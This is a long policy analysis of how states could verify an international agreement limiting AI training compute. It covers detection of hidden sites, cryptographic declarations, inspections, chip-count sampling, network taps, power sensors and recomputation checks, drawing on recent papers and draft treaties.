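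Any of the people who build an undeclared site, install its chips or run its training might reveal it to a foreign intelligence service or a treaty body. Smaller sites have fewer such people. A technician who has never seen the confidential list of declared sites also can't know that a building is missing from it. A treaty body could solve this by accepting coordinates from anyone and checking them against the list.

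None of these methods would be reliable alone against 10,000 concealed chips, but using them together raises the chance of detection. Suppose, with invented figures, that satellites have a 30% chance of exposing the site, sales records 20%, insiders 15% and electricity records 10%. If the methods were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9), or about 57%. The true figure would be lower because they are not fully independent. Splitting the cluster among small buildings, for example, makes it harder to find in both satellite images and electricity records.

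### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten call the limit of such methods the "enforcement breaking point", the threshold, in operations or a similar measure, at which a policy stops being effective. To find it, they imagine an agreement with lower and lower thresholds and ask at each level whether the policy would still catch a violation.

They put the breaking point for finding hidden sites at around 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner doesn't try to conceal them. Concealment raises it, though they are very uncertain by how much. They find no comparable breaking point for tracking new chips or monitoring known facilities, where inspectors deal with chips one at a time. Lowering the threshold makes those tasks more expensive, but it doesn't make any individual chip harder to follow.

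A cluster of 10,000 chips can reach 10²⁶ operations in 290 days, so the reference agreement is close to the breaking point on the day it takes effect. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The parties would have to lower the threshold to keep covering equally capable models, and the same 10,000 chips would reach the lower threshold sooner.

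| Years after signing | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed for a 290-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,100 |

After two years, the hidden cluster would be down to about 1 megawatt, and better chips would shrink the building further. A stage that relies on finding hidden sites from outside therefore becomes weaker the longer it lasts. This gives the parties another reason to count existing chips early, while a useful cluster is still large enough to find.

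### Committing now and revealing later

A state may be unwilling to hand over a complete declaration at the beginning. Philippe and colleagues designed a cryptographic escrow for North Korea that addresses this problem with a hash commitment to the whole declaration, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the same approach for AI agreements.

1. Officials lay a grid over the map of the country, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or between one and two kilometres. For North Korea this gives 151,200 points.
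2. They write an entry for every point, including the empty ones. An entry for a site gives its type, status and coordinates, along with a hash of a more detailed inventory that they can reveal later. It also contains a random number from each side. The Verifier's number shows that the officials didn't prepare the entry before they received it.
3. They hash each entry, then hash the results in pairs until one string is left, and give that string to the Verifier.
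4. To open an entry, the officials reveal its text and the 18 other hashes that the Verifier needs to recalculate the final string. If the result matches, the entry was part of the original declaration. The Verifier learns nothing about any other point.
5. If the Verifier suspects an undeclared site, it gives the coordinates, and the Prover must open that entry. If it describes a site, the two sides can schedule an inspection. If it is empty, a special inspection follows.
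6. At regular intervals the Prover makes a new commitment, signs it and includes a hash of the previous one, so that it can't later rewrite its history.

The empty entries make the method useful for checking completeness. If officials committed only to a list of sites, they could answer a challenge about a building by saying it was in a part of the list they had not yet opened. Because every point has an entry, they must show either a declared site or a signed statement that nothing is there.

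The method would still be practical for a larger country. A similar grid around China would have about 8 million points, and opening an entry would take 24 hashes instead of 18. The parties also don't need to trust the same hash function. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each could propose one, and they could combine the two so that the result is secure if either function is.

The Verifier is more likely to find false entries if it chooses at random which ones to open than if the Prover chooses. Suppose two of the Prover's 20 site entries understate the number of chips. If the Verifier picks five entries at random and inspects those sites, it has about a 45% chance of including at least one false entry. A Prover choosing the five could leave both out. Philippe and colleagues recognise that random selection would give the Verifier more confidence, but expect that North Korea might prefer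 to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive.

A challenge also has a drawback for the Verifier, because giving a building's coordinates tells the Prover that someone has noticed it and may point to the source of that information. The Verifier could hide its real interest by asking about many points at once, most of them chosen at random. The Prover would want to limit the number of points, since every question about a real site forces it to reveal that site.

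Philippe and colleagues let diplomacy determine how quickly entries are opened. A treaty could instead fix a delay and shorten it each year, so that the parties would leave the first stage gradually. Suppose that the Prover commits to an entry for each training run on the day the run starts, and must open the entry after 12 months in the first year of the agreement, three months in the second and 30 days in the third. For a 58-day run at one average site, the Verifier would read the entry about ten months after the run ended in the first year, about one month after it ended in the second, and about halfway through the run in the third. Only the 30-day delay would therefore alert the Verifier before the run ended. Site locations could follow a slower schedule, because data centres don't move.

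The escrow is almost useless if the Prover never opens any entries, because the string could stand for nonsense. A Prover with something to hide could commit on time every six months, receive diplomatic credit for doing so, and refuse the first request to open an entry. The refusal would not prove that the entry was false, so the treaty has to treat refusal itself as a violation. Opening listed sites, however many, will not reveal one that the Prover left out, so the Verifier needs grounds for suspicion from another source before it can issue a challenge.

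### What exists in December 2026

No two states exchange declarations of this kind. The existing measures are rules for companies, a set of voluntary promises and a communication channel, and they involve little checking of anything the reference agreement covers.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a declaration system for AI. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations in training must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also keep a record of the operations, training time and energy used, and hand it over on request. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself, demand access to them, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are stronger powers than most treaty bodies have, but they would do little to stop a government from hiding a large training run from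 a rival. They apply only to models on the European market, and the Act exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act also doesn't require anyone to list their chips, and the Commission still depends on developers' own figures for operations.

In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since accepted. By 31 December each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board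 committee review its compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The auditors will examine how models behave, which they can do without counting chips or adding up training operations. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The accord might still be useful preparation, since companies would get used to outsiders looking at their internal records. For now each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that a rival government would have no reason to trust.

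The incident channel between the United States and China involves both relevant governments, but only when something goes wrong. Stan notes that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If one side sends no alerts, the other can't tell whether it had no incidents or didn't report them. After the Shenzhen summit that month, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This promise about conduct includes no figures that either side could check.

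| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | Chip inventory | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies to the Commission | No | The Commission can examine models, but has no independent measure of training operations |
| White House accord | Companies to their own boards and auditors | No | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| US-China channel | Each government to the other, after an incident | No | None announced |

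A government could take part in the incident channel for a long time without anyone testing what it reports, as with the declarations that states exchange each year under the Biological Weapons Convention. The political signals for going further are mixed. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September agreement that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". His objection doesn't rule out an exchange of chip inventories between two states, which would not require a global body, but it would count against having an international agency check the lists.

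### How the four cheats fare

Declarations and outside checks work best against the diversion of new chips. If chip makers share their sales records with both sides, a missing shipment of 10,000 chips appears as a difference between what the factory sold and what the buyer declared. This protection does not cover chips from a factory that the Prover controls.

Whether the Verifier finds a hidden site depends on the site's size and how much effort the Prover puts into concealing it. The Verifier would probably find 100,000 chips, and has a good chance of finding 10,000 if the Prover has not tried to conceal them. It would probably miss 10,000 concealed chips, especially if they were spread across several buildings.

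The Verifier cannot detect a false description if it is plausible. It can reject a claim that a site did more operations than its chips could have managed, but it cannot tell whether a run that the Prover reports as 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations was really four times larger and lasted longer.

An undeclared training run at a declared site is the easiest violation to hide. In 90 days, 1,000,000 chips can do about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, so an extra run at the threshold uses only 3% of the fleet's capacity, and the operators can log those hours as inference. The chips are where the Prover said they were, the site draws no more power than expected, and the sales records match, so the Verifier has no discrepancy to find unless an insider reports the run.

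## On-site visits and resident inspectors

In the second stage, the Verifier sends people into the Prover's declared data centres. On an ordinary visit, they compare the chips in the building with those on the declaration. In the stronger version, some inspectors stay on site and read the developers' records as well as looking at the machines.

### A visit from notice to report

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a procedure for US officials or accredited auditors to check whether exported chips are still where they should be. Most of the procedure would also work for a treaty.

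Before the visit, the host sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors. The length of notice probably matters more than this paperwork. A Prover that had moved 5,000 chips from a declared site to a hidden one could bring them back for a visit announced a month ahead. With a day's notice, it would have to unplug, transport and reconnect about 625 eight-chip servers overnight. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests in its draft treaty that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

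At the door, inspectors check the guides' credentials against the names they received. Inside, they count the servers (an average site in the reference agreement has 6,250). Then they pick serial numbers at random from the inventory and ask to see those chips. They should pick the numbers inside the building, so that staff can't prepare the right racks beforehand. At each chip, they look for signs of tampering with the label and test whether the machine works. They photograph what they checked and write a report listing any discrepancies.

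### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't open every server in 20 data centres, but they don't need to. Suppose a fraction f of the listed chips is missing or fake. A single random check lands on a genuine chip with probability 1 − f, and n checks all land on genuine chips with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad entry is therefore:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

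If 1% of the listed chips are missing or substituted, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. In the reference agreement, 1% is 10,000 chips, enough to complete a training run at the threshold in 290 days.

| Share of listed chips missing or fake | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (50,000 chips) | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% (10,000 chips) | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
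| 0.1% (1,000 chips) | 10% | 26% | 63% |

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the fraction of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. For 95% confidence, they need about 3/f checks, where f is the missing fraction. If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks work about as well on a fleet of a million as on one of 50,000. If the parties lowered the threshold so that 1,000 missing chips in a fleet of a million mattered, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks.

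The formula assumes that inspectors sample the whole list. For 300 checks, that means about 15 chips at each of the 20 sites. If they visited only five sites, and the Prover had taken all 10,000 chips from one of the 20, they would have a 25% chance of visiting that site, however many chips they checked at each. They also have to visit the sites in quick succession, or seal them, so that the Prover can't move chips from an inspected site to one they haven't visited.

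A more serious limit is that inspectors sample from the Prover's own list. If the Prover never listed the 10,000 chips at its hidden site, f is zero and the inspectors will find nothing wrong. The count therefore works best with the sales records from the first stage. A manufacturer's records can force the Prover to list the chips it bought, and the Prover must then produce them for the count.

### Replica servers

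The formula also assumes that inspectors can recognise a fake. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men, including a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, with smuggling servers full of Nvidia chips to China. *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) describes the prosecutors' account. The real servers had allegedly left for China, so the defendants placed thousands of replicas in the warehouse where a buyer in Southeast Asia was supposed to be keeping the originals. Surveillance cameras filmed two people removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the replicas. The same replicas allegedly later fooled US Commerce Department auditors.

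If inspectors recognise a fake with probability q, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ. If 1% of the chips have been replaced with fakes and inspectors check 300, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78% when they recognise half of the fakes, and to 26% when they recognise one in ten. A state could presumably make better replicas than the alleged smugglers did.

A working data centre is harder to fake than a warehouse, because replica equipment would have to run. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that equipment works, and suggest that a powered-on chip could confirm its serial number with a cryptographic reply. This is a form of attestation, which comes in the fourth stage, but inspectors beside the machine could use a simple version earlier.

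### Between visits

A chip count can be out of date as soon as the inspectors leave, so they need a way to tell whether anyone has moved chips since. One method is a seal, such as a uniquely marked strip across a rack door that nobody can remove and replace without visible damage. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras in place at nuclear facilities.

Technicians open AI servers more often than anyone opens a container of stored nuclear material. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an average site in the reference agreement would replace 225 chips a year and break about four seals a week, even without other repairs. Somebody would have to check each replacement and apply a new seal, which is a good reason to keep an inspector on site.

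Cameras can monitor the racks when no inspector is present. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends pointing them at the chips to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies one. A synthetic video could show a full data hall while workers empty the real one. To guard against this, Avellar and Grunewald recommend using cameras with built-in cryptographic certificates that prove their identity, and placing each camera within view of another. During a live session, inspectors can also ask staff to do something unpredictable, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack.

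Avellar and Grunewald also propose checking chips without a visit. Officials would name a few serial numbers and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective for export controls, where the question is whether a chip is still in a given country, such as Malaysia. It would be much less useful for the reference agreement, because a chip from a hidden site in the Prover's own country could reach the embassy on time. The method would mainly expose replicas and chips that had gone abroad.

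### Challenge visits

None of this covers a building that the Prover has not declared. For that, the Verifier needs a challenge visit, a short-notice inspection of a place it suspects. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in once the governing council approves the visit. In the meantime, officials from the other side may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the state that requested the visit must approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

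A day is probably short enough. Workers might remove some of the chips in that time, but they couldn't get them past a watched gate, and they couldn't remove 10 megawatts of cooling equipment. An empty hall with that much cooling would not prove a violation, but the owner would have to explain it.

The draft's weak point is that the council must approve a challenge visit by consensus. The council's founding members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Even a country that eventually agreed would learn during the debate which building was under suspicion, before its 24 hours had started. It would be better for the reference agreement to give each side a fixed number of challenges that it can use without the other's consent. The limit would protect the host from endless speculative inspections.

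With only 20 visits a year, the Verifier needs good intelligence. If its analysts had a list of 200 suspicious buildings and no way to rank them, they would have a 10% chance each year of picking the right one. If they could narrow the list to 40, they would have a 50% chance.

### Why a count can't show what chips compute

Inspectors who have found every chip in its rack still don't know what any of them is doing. A server training a secret model has the same chips, cables and cooling as one running a model for customers. The reference agreement makes this harder because it allows training. Inspectors would have to distinguish a declared training run from an undeclared one, and the two could be physically identical.

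Daley borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so outsiders can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to get close to legitimate business secrets to find out which. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are as visible as heavy industry, but the same cluster may do both permitted and forbidden work.

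Measuring a site's power use or network traffic is of limited use if the Prover is trying to deceive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state could disguise training as inference by accepting, for example, a 20% slowdown. That would add about two weeks to a 58-day run. Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* points out that much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference.

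Occasional visits can also miss a run entirely. An inspector who visits a site once a year, on a random day, has a 16% chance of arriving during a 58-day run. Four evenly spaced visits a year raise the chance to 64%. An inspector who did arrive during the run would see only that the site had the right number of chips and that all of them were busy. With some notice, the operators could pause the run and load a customer's job.

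### Access in place of technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mainly argues that states can often make up for missing technology by granting more access. No sensor can yet reliably tell a hostile state's training from its inference, but an engineer who reads the code can. This replaces an engineering problem with a political one, and the paper explicitly assumes that leaders badly want an agreement.

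*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes nearly the fullest possible form of on-site inspection. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, call it whole-lab inspection. The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. They could also examine the hardware and question employees. Choussat and Khoja say that much of the monitoring system already exists, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of their experiments. AI agents could search the records and pass anything suspicious to a person.

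A resident inspector with this access would have a good chance of noticing the undeclared 58-day run. The job records would show 50,000 chips assigned to customers, and the inspector could ask to see the customers' requests. The training code would be in the company's files, the operators would save copies of the unfinished model in case of a crash, and engineers would discuss problems with the run. The Prover would need to keep the project on a separate network, with separate staff, for two months to hide all this.

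The records come from the host's own computers, however, and a government determined to cheat could order the company to prepare a sanitised copy. Inspectors could make this harder by picking a running job at random and tracing it to the physical machines, or by questioning several employees separately and asking each the same things. Choussat and Khoja suggest searching the records with either the company's own AI agents or trusted outside ones, but inspectors should choose carefully, because a company that is hiding something could tamper with its own agents.

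Choussat and Khoja claim that such joint inspection could by itself sustain "many years of delay" in AI development, giving both countries time to build better tools. They support this with argument and analogy but no trial. Their main precedent is the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases, which shows that rivals can tolerate inspectors at very sensitive sites for decades. But those inspectors saw the warheads only under covers, whereas whole-lab inspectors would read the design itself.

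### A draft treaty with inspectors in the building

Scher and colleagues have drafted treaty language that provides for a similar amount of access, but their agreement is much stricter than the reference one. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²², a ten-thousandth of the reference threshold. Because such small runs need few chips, it covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

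Each state has 120 days to bring all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips, including their locations, serial numbers and connections. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres can stay where they are, under their present owners, but small clusters may have to move into bigger buildings. Consolidation is meant to give inspectors fewer places to watch.

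A developer planning a run above 10²² operations must show its code and data to the draft treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. Inspectors may also stay permanently at covered sites, with cameras and measuring equipment, and the draft allows resident auditors in high-risk research organisations.

If the technical body can't establish that chips are staying within the rules, the operator must switch them off. This could be the most useful clause to borrow. Under the reference agreement, if 50,000 chips had unexplained work, the Verifier would have to resolve it. A power-off rule would shift that burden to the operator, who would lose money every day until the inspectors were satisfied.

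According to the draft, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Keeping two on duty around the clock at each of the 20 sites would take nearly 200 people, who would cost little compared with a million AI chips. They might be hard to recruit, though, because they would need the skill to recognise a disguised training run, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers in total.

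### What inspectors learn along the way

Daley objects to more access because every gain in assurance may also expose something valuable. One cluster might serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors looking for an undeclared run there could learn how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. The host must also consider what the other side could infer later, when it has better AI to analyse the same data.

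He expects this to produce a feedback loop. A host that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the Verifier less certain that the host is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make the host more afraid of spying. His opening example is the 1963 quarrel over the number of inspections.

The loop seems much more dangerous for whole-lab inspection than for a hardware count. An inspector who checks serial numbers learns little that the declaration hasn't already disclosed, so repeat visits add little risk for the host. An inspector who reads code and messages can't avoid learning the company's methods, even when looking only for violations.

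Daley's remedy is what he calls filterability. The parties would design checks that separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the host verify what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work for AI data centres against a hostile state. The draft treaty has a few such rules, including supervised access, logs of who looked at what, and a ban on taking storage devices out of the building. These would stop inspectors from copying a model, which is far too large to memorise, but would not stop an expert who has understood a new training method from explaining it at home.

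Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets will leak anyway. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and foreign governments can bribe or threaten insiders or break into the companies' networks. They argue that companies would struggle to keep out a state even if they tried hard, so official inspectors would add little to what the rival already gets.

This argument has some merit, but it doesn't show that the extra loss is small. Spies get fragments and can't be sure they are genuine, whereas inspectors could read the whole record and ask the people who wrote it to explain it. The country that is ahead would also lose more than it gained. How much this matters depends on the agreement. If both sides have stopped advancing, neither can openly use what it learns. Under the reference agreement, both sides keep training, so a stolen method could go into the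 next model.

### Relying on people

Machines could do some of the routine work instead. In one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe for checking AI in data centres, the parties would build special-purpose verification hardware and install it there. Inspectors can be bribed and can remember the training methods they see. A device avoids both problems and works equally well at any hour. The host can also examine a device's design in advance to see what it will record. It can't do this with inspectors, some of whom it has to assume are intelligence officers.

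Inspectors also depend on the host's goodwill. A government can delay their visas, expel a few of them after a diplomatic quarrel, or close a site on the pretext of maintenance. The treaty should specify how long a site may go without an inspector before the absence counts as a violation. A gap of 58 days is long enough to complete a training run on 50,000 chips.

Inspectors are still better than hardware at following up on unexpected findings, which is a reason to use both once the hardware exists. Until then, verification has to rely mostly on inspectors' access to sites.

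### Projects outside the inspected companies

Even perfect inspection of the leading companies would miss a secret project run by the army or an intelligence agency. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consolidating chips may not give enough assurance if a state deliberately undermines its own search for them. Their draft also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to the most sensitive facilities and uses more automated checks instead. A defence ministry may not agree otherwise, but these are the sites where a government could most easily hide a project.

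Choussat and Khoja answer that the two countries could audit the production of AI chips, since so few companies make them, then subtract the chips at visible projects and see whether many were missing. They would also use satellite images and electricity data as a backup. This would detect a very large secret project, but they are too confident about smaller ones, since a 1% error in the audit could hide 10,000 chips.

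People may be easier to trace than chips. A secret project needs experienced researchers, and a resident inspector might notice that several senior ones had left for undisclosed jobs. The draft treaty provides for monitoring where such researchers work, interviewing them, and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A state could train new researchers instead, but they would probably take longer to get the same results.

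### The four cheats under inspection

| Cheat | Short visits | Resident inspectors with access to records |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden site | Missed, unless a challenge visit goes to the right building | Usually missed, though staff who disappear may be a clue |
| Diverted new chips | Probably caught if sales records force the Prover to list them | Probably caught, and inspectors can also watch deliveries |
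| Undeclared run at a declared site | Missed | Probably caught, unless the Prover falsifies the records well |
| Falsely described run | Missed if the description is plausible | Probably caught if the lie is large |

A resident inspector may be able to detect a falsely described run from little more than its duration. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations takes 50,000 chips about 87 days. If the true figure is four times as large, the same chips will be busy for almost a year. The inspector can also catch a Prover that submits a different model for testing by watching staff hash the finished model on the day the run ends and comparing the result with the hash of the submitted model.

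A Prover would do better to cheat somewhere else if inspectors live at the declared sites. Only a challenge visit would make ten thousand chips in an undeclared building easier to find than they were in the first stage. If the parties can push for only one clause on inspections, they should probably choose the right to make challenge visits without the host's consent.

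## Sensors and network taps on existing data centres

Much of a resident inspector's evidence comes from logs and code on the host's own computers, and a determined government can falsify both. Devices installed beside the chips let the Verifier collect its own evidence. A network tap copies the data passing along a cable, and a power sensor measures the current a chip draws.

### Why not rely on the chips

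Verification would need less extra equipment if chips reported their own activity, but each side in the reference agreement already has 1,000,000 chips, and replacing them would take years. It is also very hard to convince a rival that an advanced chip has not been sabotaged. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by altering only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

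Off-chip devices can be much simpler than AI chips. A tap on an optical cable can begin with a splitter, two glass fibres fused together so that each carries a copy of the signal. A splitter has no circuits to sabotage, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. The electronics behind it mostly compute hashes, so a state could make them itself in an older factory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a hashing circuit that handles 34 gigabits a second on a Virtex-7, a programmable chip from the early 2010s.

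Each side can connect its own device to its own copy of the signal and check that the results agree, so neither has to trust the other's electronics.

### From a copied signal to a verdict

Suppose the Prover declares that the 50,000 chips at one site are answering customers' questions. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how the Verifier could check this:

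1. A question enters the data centre and the model's answer leaves it. The tap receives a copy of this traffic, along with everything else on the cable.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in batches and sends the Verifier only the hashes. Another splitter gives the Prover the same hashes, so it can check that nothing else is leaking out.
3. The Prover stores the traffic itself, with a log of which hashes belong to which job.
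4. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The Prover must supply the traffic behind them to a sealed room inside its own data centre.
5. Computers belonging to each side, and ideally to a third party, hash that traffic again. If the hashes match, the computers re-run the job on the declared model and compare the result with the answer that the customer received.
6. If all the computers agree that the sample is in order, the Verifier learns only that it passed.

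A Prover that can't produce matching traffic fails immediately. If the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be a lie or a technical fault, so the parties investigate. If the computers produce different results from one another, no result leaves the room until someone finds out why.

Re-running a large model requires fast AI chips, which the Verifier may not trust. The design therefore uses a small, secure device to give the AI server the question but not the answer that the Prover reported, so the server can't fake a match.

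*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs its chips' work, lets the Verifier check the log and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A run at the threshold needs about 3% of the fleet's capacity over 90 days, so the Verifier has to account for about 97% of the fleet's time. Chips that are secretly training a model aren't serving customers, so the Prover has to invent jobs to account for their time. If 3% of the logged work is invented, 100 random checks have about a 95% chance of including some of it, by the formula that inspectors use for counting chips.

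A Prover could also log only real jobs but exaggerate how long they took. If it overstated every job's duration by 5%, the answers would all pass verification and it would still have enough spare time for a secret run. To detect this, the Verifier would need to time the same jobs on the same type of server. The Verifier could also fill the spare memory on the Prover's servers with random data and demand pieces of it at short notice, which would leave little room for a second model.

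### When the same job gives a different answer

Recomputation is harder because AI chips don't always give identical results. They round the numbers they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how many requests the server is processing together. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, and every word after it may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which engineers gave a large model the same input 1,000 times, with randomness turned off, and got 80 different outputs.

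DiFR is their method for telling rounding errors from cheating. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. The Prover and the Verifier agree on a seed, a starting number from which both can generate the same random numbers. The Verifier then feeds the finished answer into its own copy of the model and works out which token it would have chosen at each position:

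gap = total for the Verifier's token − total for the Prover's token

With an honest Prover, the two choices are the same for over 98% of tokens, so the gap is zero. When rounding changes the choice, the two totals are nearly equal and the gap is small. A different model produces larger and more frequent gaps. The Verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because a model can process a finished text three to five times faster than it can write one.

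Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on a model compressed to 4 bits per number. DiFR distinguished it from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting compression matters because a Prover could answer customers with a compressed model, which needs fewer chips, and use the freed chips for secret training. Smaller changes, such as a slightly different randomness setting, were harder to detect when the two sides used different types of chip.

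*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues for an exact match instead. The Prover would log its chip type, its software versions and the number of requests in each batch, so that the Verifier could reproduce the rounding. This has worked on a small model, but the software is still a proof of concept. It would be worth finishing, because the Prover could hide data in any mismatch that the Verifier tolerates.

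### A gateway for everything that leaves

Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway to prevent a Prover from smuggling out the results of secret work. It sits on the link between a data centre and the outside world and hashes the traffic. It also removes places where someone could hide a message, such as the timing of data packets and the arbitrary numbers in their headers. It sends packets on a fixed schedule and replaces the header numbers with random ones that both sides help generate. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the two are combined so that neither side can choose the result.

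They have not built the device, so the paper contains estimates instead of hardware measurements. A software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times too slow for a single 100-gigabit link, but other researchers have built packet-cleaning equipment that runs at 100 gigabits a second. The storage figures below deliberately assume very inefficient storage.

| Quantity | Cluster size | Estimate |
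|---|---|---|
| Hashes that the Verifier stores each year | 100,000 chips | 200 petabytes |
| Traffic that the Prover stores each year | 100,000 chips | 1,260 petabytes, on about €22.5 million of hard drives |
| Data that could leave through faked hardware failures | 200,000 chips | About 1 kilobit a day |
| Data that could leave hidden in the models' answers | 200,000 chips | About 40 megabits a second |

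The storage costs less than 1% as much as the data centre. Data hidden in the answers is a serious problem. If the Verifier tolerates small mismatches, the Prover can send a message by choosing between nearly equal tokens, at about 0.1 bits per token. At 40 megabits a second, a one-terabyte model could be leaked in under three days. An average site in the reference agreement has a quarter as many chips, so the leak would take about nine days. Both figures assume the worst case, in which every chip is busy and the Prover controls every answer, but even nine days is short compared with a 58-day training run.

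The hashes could also reveal customers' conversations. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing larger batches.

Even a perfect gateway would not directly stop secret training inside the building. The model could not leave, but the Prover might still use it there and send out short, valuable answers.

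### Taps inside the cluster

To observe training itself, the Verifier would need taps on the cables between servers. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap at one level of the network misses traffic that stays below it. Taps on the cables between racks, for example, miss traffic between servers in the same rack.

Taps placed closer to the chips would have to copy far more data. According to Baker and colleagues, connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, while those between chips carry terabytes. Storing everything from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples.

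Inference is easier to monitor than training because a group of a few hundred chips can serve customers without exchanging much data with other groups. A training run may spread over the whole cluster, so either the monitored perimeter must cover the whole cluster or the taps must work on the fastest cables in the building. Amodo is still investigating whether splitters work reliably at those speeds, so the first taps will probably be better at confirming that declared inference is genuine than at checking declared training.

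### Power sensors and workload classifiers

A power sensor exposes fewer secrets than a network tap that can read the data, but it can still help identify a job, because the current dips briefly each time a training run updates the model. Researchers use such patterns to build workload classifiers, which learn from labelled recordings to distinguish training from inference and other work.

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that used data on power, network traffic and chip activity to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That accuracy was measured when nobody was trying to fool the classifiers.

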